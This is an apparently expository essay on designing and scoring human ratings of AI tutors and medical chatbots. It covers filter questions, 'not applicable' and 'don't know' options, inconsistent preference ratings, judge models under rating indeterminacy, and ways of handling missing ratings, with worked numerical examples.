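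A "not applicable" button takes almost no effort to write and adds no questions, so it is a good choice for an item that nearly always applies. However, the rater makes two decisions and records only one. If one rater chooses "not applicable" and another gives the lowest rating, they may disagree about whether the student made a mistake, whether the tutor should have responded, or only what the button means.

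A filter question records the first decision separately. Brodeur and colleagues sent a survey to the clinic's staff after each appointment, and in 16 of the 60 completed surveys the respondent said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. The researchers calculated their results from the other 44, of which 33 (75%) described preparing with AMIE as helpful. Counting the 16 as neutral answers would have lowered the figure to 55% and mixed the quality of the summaries with the clinic's success in delivering them.

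A filter would also have helped with a question for actors in the 2024 study about whether the doctor acknowledged mistakes, which was meant to apply only when the doctor made a mistake and someone pointed it out. Tu and colleagues left a scenario out of the comparison if either consultation was rated "Cannot rate / Does not apply", and 41 of the 149 scenarios remained. If the actors followed the rule, then in more than a quarter of the scenarios AMIE and the physician both made a mistake that someone pointed out. That seems like a lot for consultations of 20 minutes or less. Some actors may have answered "yes" or "no" when there was no mistake to acknowledge, and first asking them whether there had been one would have shown if this happened.

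Filter questions need not add much work, because one event can determine whether several items apply. For LearnLM's questionnaire, raters could report whether the student made a mistake, got something right, became frustrated or discouraged, and got stuck. These would cover six of the nine conditional statements, since the two about feedback apply if the student got anything right or wrong. They would add eight answers to the 65 for each pair of conversations, but in most cases each "no" would remove at least one later item. Raters should answer all four questions before seeing the items that depend on them, because otherwise they will soon learn that "no" shortens the questionnaire.

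The other three conditional statements, about analogies, proactive guidance and uncertainty, depend on what the tutor should have done. Jurenka and colleagues first asked whether a tutor should demonstrate a quality, then whether it did. Tu and colleagues combined both judgements in one question about whether the doctor was right to recommend a follow-up appointment. Specialists chose from four answers, depending on whether the patient needed a follow-up and whether the doctor suggested one, so they could answer for every consultation. A doctor who rightly suggested nothing got a "yes", and one who failed to suggest a necessary appointment got a "no".

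The same four answers would suit LearnLM's item on uncertainty. The tutor checking a simple sum would get credit for expressing no doubt, and raters would choose different answers for a tutor that hedged about everything and one that was always confident. The format is less suitable for measuring how well someone does something. In the follow-up question, the only favourable answer when a patient needed an appointment is that the doctor recommended "an appropriate follow-up", so no answer accurately describes a doctor who recommended the wrong kind.

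Researchers can decide in advance whether an item applies if that depends on something they already know. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus*, studied AI teaching assistants that reply to students in online course forums. Their rubric covers five skills, from clearing up confusion to helping students build knowledge together, each rated 0, 1, 2 or "NA". They had a model answer 300 real questions twice, once without seeing any posts by other students and once with the ten most similar posts. For the answers written without those posts, the researchers left the fifth skill unrated, so the two annotators didn't have to decide whether it applied and couldn't disagree about it.

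That decision was reasonable for testing what a model does with the information it has. A university choosing an assistant might decide differently, because an assistant that can't see the forum is probably worse at getting students to learn from one another, and the university would have reason to record that weakness. An assistant can also encourage students to compare answers with their classmates without having read any posts. Leaving an item out in advance can therefore hide a failure in the same way as AMIE's option, although the researcher can at least state the rule. The data should also have separate codes for items that the researcher left out and items that an annotator marked "NA".

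Evaluators can sometimes write a scenario so that an item applies. In one of LearnLM's medical scenarios, the student asks for a quiz on jaundice in newborns and deliberately gets the first answer wrong, so every tutor should have a mistake to respond to. This makes the comparison fairer than waiting for mistakes to happen, but it can fail if the tutor won't give a quiz or the person playing the student forgets the plan, so someone still has to check that the planned event took place.

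Some items don't need a not-applicable option. Every tutor's response has a length, so a rater can always judge whether it was too long. But omitting the option is risky for an item such as AMIE's on responding to emotions "expressed by the patient". The physicians had no option to decline, and all 98 conversations received a rating, 87 of them the highest. It's unlikely that every patient expressed an emotion while typing about an urgent-care complaint. A rating can still mean something when a patient showed no emotion, because the rubric's criteria include inviting patients to talk about their feelings. Readers can't separate those ratings, though, from ratings of how AMIE responded to patients who were upset.

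### A recommended wording and layout

An item that depends on an event in the conversation usually works best as a filter question followed by a scale with two separate opt-out responses. LearnLM's item on guiding students to discover their mistakes could look like this:

| Part of the item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Filter question | "Did the student make any mistakes?" Yes / No / Can't tell |
| Rating, shown after "Yes" | "How effectively did the tutor guide the student to find them?" Not at all / Slightly / Moderately / Very / Extremely effectively |
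| Note under the scale | "If the tutor should have done this and didn't, choose 'not at all effectively'." |
| First way out | "Not applicable: the tutor was right not to do this" |
| Second way out | "Can't judge", followed by a choice of reason: "I don't know the subject well enough", "The conversation doesn't show it" or "The question is unclear" |

The filter question concerns a fact about the student, so several raters can check it against the same transcript. If the answer is "no", the analyst also knows why the rating is missing, and no one has to choose between two overlapping reasons.

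The note is there so that raters score omissions on the scale instead of marking them "not applicable". Raters are most likely to need it when a tutor has done nothing, because "not applicable" seems most natural then.

The first opt-out is for the few cases in which the event happened but the tutor was right to ignore it. In LearnLM's algebra scenario, for instance, English isn't the student's first language, and a tutor might sensibly ignore a grammatical slip in an otherwise correct answer.

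"Can't judge" has to be separate from "not applicable" because the evaluator needs to respond to it differently. If many raters don't know the subject, the evaluator needs other raters. If the conversation doesn't show what the item is about, the problem is the interface or the choice of rater. If the question is unclear, the writer should change it. None of these problems is evidence about the tutor, whereas a high rate of "not applicable" may be.

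Both opt-out options should appear below the scale, unnumbered and separated from it by a visible gap. If "not applicable" comes right after "extremely effectively" in the same row, it looks like a sixth point, and a rater moving quickly could click it by mistake.

Choosing "not applicable" should take about as much effort as giving a rating. LearnLM's raters had to explain that choice in writing, which made it more work. Letting raters pick a reason from a list removes most of the extra effort. Written explanations are still worth requiring in a pilot, when the survey writer doesn't yet know which reasons to list, and an optional text box can stay afterwards.

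The evaluator should also include at least one item that penalizes a tutor for preventing the event another item depends on. LearnLM already has suitable statements, such as the one about not giving away answers too quickly. A tutor that solves everything itself will score badly on that statement, as long as raters can't mark it "not applicable".

Items that apply to every output don't need the filter or the "not applicable" option. Items that require special knowledge, especially accuracy, should keep the "can't judge" option, and the phrase "to the best of my knowledge" should be removed from the wording.

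The layout matters most when a tutor leaves the student nothing to do. Suppose the tutor in the programming scenario writes out the corrected line in its first message. An expert using LearnLM's option could argue that no mistake was left to discover, select "no opportunity" and give no rating. With the recommended layout, the expert would first report that the student had made a mistake, which is plain from the code, and would then have good reason to choose "not at all effectively".

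## What happens when raters may decline to rate

The layout recommended for LearnLM's item offers raters two ways to avoid giving a number. Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether options like these improve the data. Some think people will make up opinions if they have to answer, while others think people who do have opinions will decline to save effort if they may.

### Answers without opinions

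The worry about made-up opinions goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues the correlation between interviews was low, and about as low across two years as across four. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the correlation should have been lower across four years. Converse concluded that many of them had no opinion and had answered more or less at random. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

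A simple model shows why a low, flat correlation is consistent with guessing. Suppose a share *s* of people have a fixed opinion for or against a policy, split evenly, and everyone else tosses a coin at each interview. The correlation between answers at any two interviews is then *s*, however far apart the interviews are. Under this model, a correlation of 0.3 would mean 70% of people were guessing, although misread questions would also lower the correlation.

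Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the ratings used to train language models may also be non-attitudes. They searched two datasets for people who had rated the same or similar material twice. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Both used 100-point scales, and the researchers called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

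In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, yet the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs. Both figures can be right only if the more inconsistent half of the raters supplied at most 241 of the pairs, so the figure for the typical rater is based on fairly little data. In PluriHarms, the overall rate was 35.7%, but this includes pairs in which one request was supposed to be more harmful, where a 15-point difference could be correct. A cleaner test uses three pairs of requests with the same meaning, for which 70.8% of 281 comparisons were within 15 points and 16.7% differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help with defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

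The researchers also classified 44 cases from PRISM in which someone rated identical replies to the same prompt inconsistently. They called 25 of these non-attitudes, including a routine reply to "Hello" that one person rated 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 were *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers attributed four of the remaining cases to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view.

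These 44 cases show that the problem exists, but not how common it is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also depended partly on content: a greeting counted as something nobody could have a real preference about, so it isn't surprising that all the inconsistent ratings of generic content were classified as non-attitudes. PRISM's participants also rated replies from several models side by side, so the same greeting may have looked better next to a worse reply.

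When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Removing one of two equal halves would move the overall average by only about half that much, although the paper's summary presents the full 13.2 points as the shift caused by filtering.

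It is less clear that the new labels are better. A filter for consistency keeps people who give every request the same rating. It also favours people who rate mostly near the top of the scale, where ratings have less room to vary. That could explain part of the strong negative correlation (−0.65) between inconsistency and average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering produces better models. They also note that a consistency check can't detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the researcher meant something else.

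The researchers argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, because it persisted among raters who passed attention checks and varied with content and wording. Demographic, political and psychological traits hardly predicted it, so developers couldn't easily avoid it by recruiting different raters. The researchers also argue against relying on averaging or a more sophisticated statistical model to deal with the errors, because the errors skew towards lower harm ratings, and a response with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on context. If repeating every rating would cost too much, they suggest repeating a small subset. They accept that it is still unclear how common non-attitudes are in other datasets.

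None of these tests shows that a "don't know" option would have prevented the inconsistent ratings. The person who rated the reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 might never have chosen that option, since greetings are easy to understand.

### Do people use the option to avoid work?

The best-known evidence against letting people decline to answer comes from *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick and colleagues, 2002), which analysed nine experiments in three household surveys from around 1990. Some people could choose "no opinion" and others could not. People chose it more often when they had little education, when they were putting in little effort, and late in the survey. The remaining answers were no more stable over time than those from people without the option, although they should have been if the option had mainly removed guesses. Krosnick and colleagues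 concluded that many people who chose "no opinion" had opinions they could have reported. Many survey organisations now leave the option out.

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) tested this advice online in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*. They asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies and randomly gave half of them a "don't know" option. Everyone could also skip questions. People with the option declined to answer 15% of the time, while the others skipped only 10 of 19,240 questions (0.05%), so permission to skip is a poor substitute for a visible option.

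People chose "don't know" most often on difficult subjects. About 38.5% chose it for the estate tax and 20% for capital gains tax, compared with roughly 6–13% for the other policies. People who knew little about politics chose it about twice as often as those who knew a lot. People who had the option and still gave an opinion were more confident in that opinion, as we'd expect if the least confident had chosen "don't know".

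It is harder to tell whether the remaining opinions were more accurate. Across all eight policies, the option moved the balance of opinion by only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. But among people who knew little about politics, support for keeping the estate tax was close to 50% without the option and 39% with it. Random guessing pulls results towards 50%, which fits the direction of this change, but its size is harder to explain by guessing alone. If half of this group had guessed and the rest had split 39 to 61, support without the option would have been 44.5%. The estimate is imprecise, and some of those who didn't know may have leaned towards keeping the tax.

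On four other policies, the option also moved this group's answers away from 50%, though the change was not always statistically reliable, and on three it did not. Well-informed people's answers changed little on most policies, so for them the option mainly reduced the number of answers. Elkjær and Wlezien read this as support for both sides of the dispute: people who lack the information guess if they have to answer, and people who have it sometimes choose "don't know" to save effort.

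Research on brands gives more support for offering the option. Dolnicar and Rossiter (2009), in *Not offering don't know options in brand image surveys contaminates data*, estimated that almost 20% of the data on a little-known fast-food restaurant was contaminated when people had no way to say they didn't know. People also often took "neither agree nor disagree" to mean "don't know". In a later experiment with about 2,000 people and several answer formats, Dolnicar and Grün (2014), in *Including don't know answer options in brand image surveys improves data quality*, found that people used "don't know" mainly when they couldn't answer, rather than to finish quickly.

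The brand results don't necessarily contradict those of Krosnick and colleagues. Someone who has never eaten at a restaurant can't work out whether its food is spicy by thinking harder, but people may be able to form a view of a policy after a moment's thought. Rating items include both kinds of question. A literature teacher can't judge the accuracy of an explanation of Python code by trying harder. But almost any attentive reader can decide whether the explanation was easy to follow, so mostly tired raters would choose a "can't judge" option on that item.

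Some response formats also let raters skip a judgement without an explicit option to decline. Dolnicar, Rossiter and Grun (2012) compared ways of asking which attributes people associate with a brand. When people ticked whichever attributes applied, 41% of the associations were stable, compared with 59% on a seven-point scale and 70% when people had to answer yes or no for each attribute. A yes-or-no answer is easier to repeat than an exact point out of seven, which may explain part of its advantage over the scale, but not why ticking did so badly. The researchers attribute that to people leaving boxes empty for associations they did hold. Raters asked to tick every fault in an AI output can likewise leave boxes empty for faults they noticed.

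### Why "not applicable" is a different case

Most of this evidence is about "don't know" answers, which describe the rater's own state of mind, so researchers can only test them indirectly, for example by asking again later or comparing groups. But "not applicable" is usually a claim about the output. If a rater says that the item about discovering mistakes doesn't apply, another person can read the transcript and see whether the student made any. When several raters rate the same conversation, a "not applicable" from only one of them is easy to find and check.

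A high rate of "not applicable" is also less suspicious than a high rate of "don't know". When 38.5% of people say they don't know what they think about the estate tax, a researcher may wonder how many of them had a view. If 40% of raters mark an item about frustration "not applicable", 40% of the students may never have been frustrated.

Forcing a rating also causes different problems when raters lack knowledge and when an item doesn't apply. People who guess about the estate tax tend to be those who know least about it, so choosing better-informed people would reduce the problem. Expertise doesn't help when there is nothing to rate. If an experienced teacher has to rate how a tutor handled a student's frustration, but the student was cheerful, the teacher will probably rate something else, such as the tutor's general warmth, and give the same sensible-looking number if asked again. Consistency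 tests like those of Ghafouri and colleagues wouldn't detect this.

The survey findings about effort probably carry over, because a tired rater can use either option to avoid reading closely. Some "not applicable" answers are harder to check than others. Two people can agree that a tutor ignored a grammar mistake but disagree about whether it should have. An evaluator who wants to estimate how often raters use "not applicable" lazily should therefore start with items that depend on whether something plainly happened in the transcript.

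### What a required reason does

LearnLM requires raters to justify each "not applicable" answer, which should deter them from using the option to save effort. It may also deter them from using it when it is correct, in which case they will rate something that never happened.

In an example with invented figures, an item applies to 700 of 1,000 conversations. If raters don't have to give a reason for choosing "not applicable", they choose it in 90% of the conversations where it is correct and 10% of those where it isn't. If they do have to give a reason, the shares fall to 60% and 2%.

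| Answer | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "not applicable" | 270 | 180 |
| Wrong "not applicable" | 70 | 14 |
| Rating of something that didn't happen | 30 | 120 |
| Rating of something that did | 630 | 686 |

The share of "not applicable" answers that are wrong falls from 21% to 7%, but the share of ratings with no basis rises from 5% to 15%. An evaluator who saw only that the total number of "not applicable" answers had fallen from 340 to 194 might conclude that raters were working harder. Checking samples of both the ratings and the "not applicable" answers would reveal the problem.

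No published experiment seems to compare rating AI outputs with and without a required reason. The closest evidence comes from web surveys. *Handling Do-Not-Know Answers* (2016) reports an online panel experiment that compared several ways of handling "don't know" answers. The least information was missing when people saw no "don't know" option and could skip questions, but got a polite follow-up whenever they did. So even a small obstacle can reduce missing answers, but the data aren't necessarily better, because some people who answered after the follow-up may have guessed.

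Experiments with filter questions provide more direct evidence that people learn to avoid work. A survey can ask the follow-up questions immediately after each filter, or it can ask all the filters first. People usually answer "yes" to more filters when all of them come first. They may be agreeing more readily, or people in the other format may have learned that "yes" leads to more questions. Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Mechanisms of Misreporting to Filter Questions in Surveys*, compared telephone answers with administrative records and found strong support for the second explanation. Asking all the filters first also produced more accurate answers. The effect did not appear every time.

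This supports asking all four of LearnLM's possible filter questions first, but that order will protect the data less than it would in an ordinary survey. LearnLM's raters filled in the same questionnaire so often that they would soon know which answers shortened it, whatever the order.

A better protection is to make both answers take about the same time. After "No, the student made no mistakes", the form could ask whether the student answered correctly or never attempted anything. This takes about as long as rating how well the tutor handled a mistake, so a rater saves little time by falsely answering "no". The extra answer is also useful because, if the student never attempted anything, the tutor may have done all the work.

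### When more than one answer is reasonable

Sometimes a rater understands the item, knows the subject and can see everything relevant, but considers two answers equally defensible. "Not applicable", "don't know" and any single rating would all be inaccurate. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects the choice of a *judge model*, an AI model that rates outputs in place of people. Evaluators usually choose the judge whose ratings agree most with those of human raters, who usually have to pick one answer.

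The alternative is to let raters select every answer they consider reasonable. The selected answers form a *response set*. For the question "Is this response toxic?", the set can be only "yes", only "no", or both. Under *forced choice*, a rater who finds both answers reasonable still has to choose one, and the data won't show that the other was acceptable.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), breaks the answers that raters give to one output into three parts:

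observed answers = **F** × **E** × **θ**

Here **θ** lists, for each response set, the share of raters who hold it as their careful view. **E** is a table of error rates, the chances that a rater with one view reports another, for instance because they overlooked something. **F** is a table of how raters choose when they must pick one answer from their set.

Suppose that 20% of people accept only "yes", 40% accept only "no" and 40% accept either, and that nobody makes a mistake. If people who accept either answer choose "yes" a quarter of the time, the observed share of "yes" is 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.25, or 30%. Compare two judge models, each run many times on the same response. Model A's runs split into these three groups in the same proportions as the people, but it always chooses "yes" when it accepts either answer. Model B never accepts both answers.

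| Rater | Only "yes" | Only "no" | Either | Chooses "yes" when forced | Accepts "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Model A | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Under forced choice, model B matches people perfectly and model A looks much too strict. Suppose a company removes any response for which at least half of raters would accept the label "toxic". The company would remove this response if it relied on people or model A, but leave it up if it relied on model B. An evaluator who chose model B based on the forced-choice results would have the wrong judge, and collecting more forced answers would only make that choice look more certain.

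If a quarter of the people who accept either answer overlook the case for "yes", the observed share falls from 30% to 27.5%. An evaluator who has only the forced answers can't tell whether the missing 2.5 points came from mistakes, different views or a different habit of choosing, because many combinations of **θ**, **E** and **F** produce the same result.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The judges that standard methods selected performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The researchers measured how well a judge reproduced people's decisions about which outputs to block, or their estimate of how many outputs had some quality. The models also differed widely in how they handled forced choice. In the earlier version, which tested eight models, the researchers estimated how often a model that had called a summary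 not fluent would also have accepted "fluent". The estimates ranged from 10% to 53%.

The weakness of that version is that the existing datasets contained no response sets from people, so the researchers had to assume how people resolve such cases. They tried assumptions across the range they had found in the models. The experiments therefore show how badly an evaluator could choose, but new ratings would be needed to measure how bad the actual choices were. The method also assumes that all raters resolve a given ambiguity with the same probabilities, although some people may habitually give the benefit of the doubt.

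Their preferred remedy is to tell raters what to do when more than one answer is reasonable, for example by adding a "maybe" option and instructing raters to use it in exactly that case. Where this isn't practical, they recommend collecting response sets. If an evaluator already has forced answers, a small sample with both forced answers and response sets can be enough to estimate **F**. In the experiments, 100 such pairs worked almost as well as knowing **F** exactly.

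Response sets are harder to collect on a seven-point scale, where a rater could choose 127 combinations. Few of these make sense, since someone who accepts 3 and 5 will normally accept 4. An evaluator could instead ask for the lowest and highest reasonable ratings, which leaves 28 possible ranges. Each rater then has to give twice as many answers, so this suits a small sample better than a full study. Ranges would also help explain inconsistent ratings like those in PRISM. If the person who rated the answer about Kanye West 87 and then 54 considered everything from 50 to 90 reasonable, the two ratings don't conflict.

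The same ambiguity can arise between a rating and "not applicable". When a tutor gives away the solution before the student has tried anything, a rater could reasonably choose either "not at all effectively" or "not applicable" for an item about guiding the student. If people usually choose "not applicable" and a judge model usually chooses the lowest rating, they will seem to disagree about the tutor even if they read the conversation the same way. The note under the scale in the recommended layout settles such cases in advance, if the judge model receives it too.

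## Scoring items that were not rated on every output

Suppose raters read 100 conversations with each of two AI tutors, 50 on easy topics and 50 on hard ones. One item, rated from 1 to 7, is "The tutor adapts when the student is stuck." Some students never get stuck, so raters mark the item "not applicable" for those conversations.

| | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy conversations with a rating | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
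| Average on easy conversations | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Hard conversations with a rating | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Average on hard conversations | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Average of all ratings | 5.0 | 5.1 |

Tutor A scores half a point higher than tutor B on both kinds of conversation, but B has the higher overall average because four-fifths of its ratings come from easy conversations, compared with half of A's. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

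The evaluator can correct it by averaging the scores for each kind of conversation separately, then weighting the two averages equally, because half the scenarios were easy and half were hard. Tutor A then scores 5.0 and tutor B 4.5. If 70% of real users' questions were easy, the evaluator could weight the easy average at 70%, which gives 5.4 and 4.9. Tutor A leads by half a point whatever the weights are, as long as they are the same for both tutors.

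Replacing each "not applicable" with a number is much less safe.

| Treatment of "not applicable" | Tutor A | Tutor B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 5.0 | 5.1 | B |
| Left out, with equal weights for easy and hard | 5.0 | 4.5 | A |
| Counted as 1 | 4.2 | 3.05 | A |
| Counted as 4 | 4.8 | 4.55 | A |
| Counted as 7 | 5.4 | 6.05 | B |

If the evaluator counts each unrated item as *c*, A's average is 4.00 + 0.20*c* and B's is 2.55 + 0.50*c*. The averages are equal when *c* is about 4.83, and A wins only if *c* is lower. Setting *c* to the scale's midpoint happens to put A, the better tutor, first here, but it halves A's lead. If the evaluator doesn't report the replacement, readers won't know that it may have decided which tutor won.

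A reader could have seen that something was wrong from the coverage, which is the share of conversations with a rating. Overall coverage is 80% for A and 50% for B. The difference comes from the hard conversations, where coverage is 80% for A and 20% for B; on easy ones it is 80% for both. An average should therefore always appear beside its coverage, for each kind of conversation if possible.

### Which question the score answers

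The two tutors' scores could be used to answer at least three questions. The first is how well a tutor adapts when its student gets stuck, which the existing ratings measure. The second is how well it would have adapted if every student had got stuck, which requires estimating ratings that nobody gave. The third is how well whole conversations go, including those in which nobody gets stuck. On that question, a tutor that explains things so clearly that students rarely struggle deserves credit, which it can't get from this item.

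Raters' reasons for choosing "not applicable" help decide how to handle each conversation. Suppose in 30 of B's 40 unrated hard conversations, the tutor gave away the solution before the student could get stuck. In six, the student managed without help, and in four, the rater didn't know the subject well enough to judge.

The evaluator can send those four to another rater and leave out the six, but must decide how to score the other 30. If the evaluator considers giving away the solution the worst possible way to handle a hard topic, those conversations can count as 1. B's average on hard conversations then falls from 3.5 to about 1.6. The lower score is defensible if the evaluator states the rule and also reports the average without it.

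*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee et al., 2026) compared a video version of the medical chatbot AMIE with a text-only version and with physicians on video calls. Actors played patients in 100 scenarios. One item rated how far the doctor used live video to gather information. The text version had no video, yet it scored 30%, or 2.2 on the item's five-point scale. This low score is fair if the question is what video adds to a consultation. If the question is how well AMIE uses the information it has, the item doesn't apply to the text version.

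The study also scored each consultation on a 20-point checklist written for its scenario. The text version earned 75% of the points and the video version 83%. In the one checklist that the paper prints in full, four of the 20 points are for perception and examination, such as noticing visible discomfort. The text version earned 41% of the points of this kind, and the video version 74%. If every checklist divides its points in the same way, leaving these out gives 83% for text and 85% for video, which reduces the gap from eight percentage points to two. Either comparison is legitimate, depending on whether perception and examination should count towards the score.

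Other evaluators exclude inapplicable items from the denominator. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses* describes this for 132 chatbot answers to dental patients' questions. The item on numerical information applied only to answers that contained numbers, and the item on tables applied to just two answers, both from Gemini. These rules are easy to check because anyone can see whether an answer has a table. However, an answer can score higher by including less. An answer that meets 10 of 12 applicable criteria scores 83%, but adding a badly labelled table would lower its score to 10 of 13, or 77%.

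### Missing at random and not at random

When evaluators leave out unrated conversations, they make an assumption about what the missing ratings would have been. Statisticians distinguish three cases.

Ratings are *missing completely at random* if the chance of getting one doesn't depend on the conversation or on how well the tutor did. Tutor B's ratings don't fit this definition because it got ratings on 80% of its easy conversations and 20% of its hard ones.

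They are *missing at random* if the chance depends only on things the evaluator knows. Here that would mean

P(rated | difficulty, rating) = P(rated | difficulty)

where "rating" is the number the conversation would have received. Among hard conversations, those that B would have handled well would be no more likely to get a rating than those it would have handled badly. B's ten rated hard conversations can then stand in for the other 40, and the equally weighted score of 4.5 is a fair estimate.

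If B tended to give away the solution when it would otherwise have adapted badly, its ratings are *missing not at random*. The ten rated hard conversations are then better than the rest, and 3.5 is too high. The ratings alone can't rule this out, but the evaluator can calculate how wrong the first assumption would have to be to change the result. For B to match A, its 40 unrated hard conversations would have to average 4.75, which is 1.25 points higher than the ten rated ones. If they would have averaged lower than the rated ones, A's lead is larger than it appears.

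*Assessment of Day-to-Day Functioning in Prodromal and Early Huntington Disease* reports a similar problem. Of the people with Huntington's disease, 32% had not driven in the previous two weeks or never drove, compared with 10% of people at an earlier stage. The researchers left these people out of the driving analysis, but warned that the answers were "certainly not missing at random". One possible reason is that relatives notice someone having difficulty and take over. A tutor that takes over a student's problem has a similar effect, because the conversations that would have shown the most difficulty drop out of the data.

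The word "missing" is also misleading when no student got stuck, because it suggests that a rating exists and nobody recorded it. Any rating filled in would be a guess about a conversation that didn't happen. *Understanding non-performance reports for instrumental activity of daily living items* is about people who don't do some everyday task for reasons other than their health. One of the four methods it compares is *multiple imputation*, which fills each gap several times with plausible values predicted from other information, such as the person's age, education and general health. This assumes that the values are missing at random, which is more believable when the predictions use everything that affects whether a value is missing. For tutors, that would include the scenario and the ratings on other items.

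Imputed values can't confirm the assumption used to produce them. In *Structural validity and test-retest reliability of the Patient Reported Inventory of Self-Management*, Swedish 70-year-olds answered 36 items about how easily they managed their chronic conditions. The researchers imputed the skipped answers, then the "not applicable" answers. For 30 items, more than 70% of the values imputed for "not applicable" were "easily" or "very easily". The researchers concluded that some people had chosen "not applicable" because their conditions didn't affect them in that way. That may be right, but the method predicts missing answers from the answers other people gave, so if most of those were "easily", most of the imputed values will be too, whatever "not applicable" meant.

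### What health questionnaires do with "not relevant"

Doctors have dealt with this problem for decades, and it sometimes affects treatment. The Dermatology Life Quality Index (DLQI) asks ten questions about how a skin disease affected the patient's life in the past week. Each answer scores from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "very much", so the total runs from 0 to 30. Eight questions also offer "not relevant", which the official scoring counts as 0. A patient who plays no sport therefore gets the same score on the sport question as one whose skin did not interfere with sport at all.

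Rencz, Mitev and colleagues (2021), in *A Rasch model analysis of two interpretations of 'not relevant' responses*, compared scoring "not relevant" as 0 with treating it as missing. They used data from 425 Hungarian patients with psoriasis, 166 of whom had chosen "not relevant" at least once. The Rasch model estimates how badly affected each patient is and how badly affected people have to be before they report a problem on each item. When "not relevant" was scored as 0, the items on sport, work and sexual difficulties, which had the most "not relevant" answers, fitted the model poorly. When it was treated as missing, all ten items fitted. The questionnaire's reliability hardly changed (0.910 and 0.914), so an evaluator who checked only reliability would have missed the problem.

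Earlier research cited by Rencz and colleagues found that patients who answered "not relevant" had more severe disease than those who answered "not at all". Some of the patients who answered "not relevant" may have given up sport because of their skin.

A proposed correction, the DLQI-R, replaces each "not relevant" with the patient's average on the other items. If *m* items are not relevant, the new total is the old one multiplied by 10/(10 − *m*). A patient with 9 points and two irrelevant items would go from 9 to 11.25. Many national guidelines require a score above 10, along with a measure of the skin damage itself, to classify psoriasis as moderate to severe, so the scoring rule could affect which treatment this patient is offered. *Health-related quality of life impact of scabies in the Solomon Islands* calculates the corrected score and also checks how often people chose "not relevant"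 on each question, which is a sensible combination. A newer version of the index, described in *Validation and application of the Dermatology Life Quality Index score*, adds a fifth answer option but still follows the official rule of counting "not relevant" as 0.

The correction assumes that an irrelevant item would have scored the same as the patient's other items, but people report itching much more readily than sexual difficulties. Replacing an answer about sex with an average that includes itching therefore tends to overstate the problem. *Imputation by the mean score should be avoided* argues against filling gaps with averages when the reason for the gap is related to what the questionnaire measures. It recommends fitting the Rasch model to the answers people gave, because the model allows for some items being harder to endorse than others.

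Other questionnaires have given "not applicable" different values. In *Psychometric properties of the abbreviated version of the Scale to Assess Unawareness*, one scoring of a schizophrenia scale counts "not applicable" as 0 and "aware" as 1, and higher scores mean less insight. A patient without a symptom therefore appears to have more insight than one who has the symptom and is aware of it.

*Development of a tool to measure person-centered maternity care in developing settings* counted "not applicable" as the best possible answer and acknowledged that this made care look better. Treating those answers as missing would have excluded about half of the urban sample. If raters marked each of LearnLM's 29 statements "not applicable" 5% of the time, independently of the others, an analysis that required an answer to every item could use only 23% of conversations. An analysis should therefore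 use whatever ratings a conversation has.

*Practical methods for dealing with 'not applicable' item responses* (Holman et al., 2004) compared four methods on 392 people's answers about 32 everyday activities. One left out the "not applicable" answers, as if those questions had not been asked. A second copied answers from similar people in the data, a third modelled each person's tendency to respond, and a fourth filled the gaps with values from outside the data. The first three methods gave almost the same results. For example, they estimated the difficulty of running for more than 15 minutes at 3.71 to 3.77, while the fourth estimated it at 3.49. The fourth method also made easy activities look harder, so the activities seemed more alike in difficulty than they were. The differences were only about one or two standard errors, but there was little reason to use the fourth method's arbitrary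 values when leaving the answers out worked as well as the more elaborate methods.

Trying several methods of handling "not applicable" answers is worthwhile even if the evaluator expects to use only one. *Development and psychometric testing of the clinical networks engagement tool* tried removing them, counting them as the bottom or middle of the scale, imputing them and keeping them as a separate category. Support staff had chosen "not applicable" more often than leaders did, and the answer was more common on items about the highest levels of engagement. Removing people who gave such answers would leave mainly those who were most involved, and it reduced the sample for later analyses from 424 to 310.

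### What it costs to drop a pair

AMIE's developers usually compare ratings scenario by scenario and leave out any scenario where either side lacks a rating. Both sides then keep the same mix of easy and hard cases, which prevents the kind of reversal in the first example.

Suppose that tutors A and B went through the same 100 scenarios and that, within the easy scenarios and within the hard ones, "not applicable" answers for A were independent of those for B. About 32 easy scenarios and eight hard ones would then have ratings for both tutors. Over these 40, A would average 5.6 and B 5.1, so the comparison would correctly show A half a point ahead.

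The first drawback is lower precision. With 40 scenarios instead of 100, the margin of error is about 1.6 times as large. Half of A's 80 ratings go unused because B has no ratings for the same scenarios.

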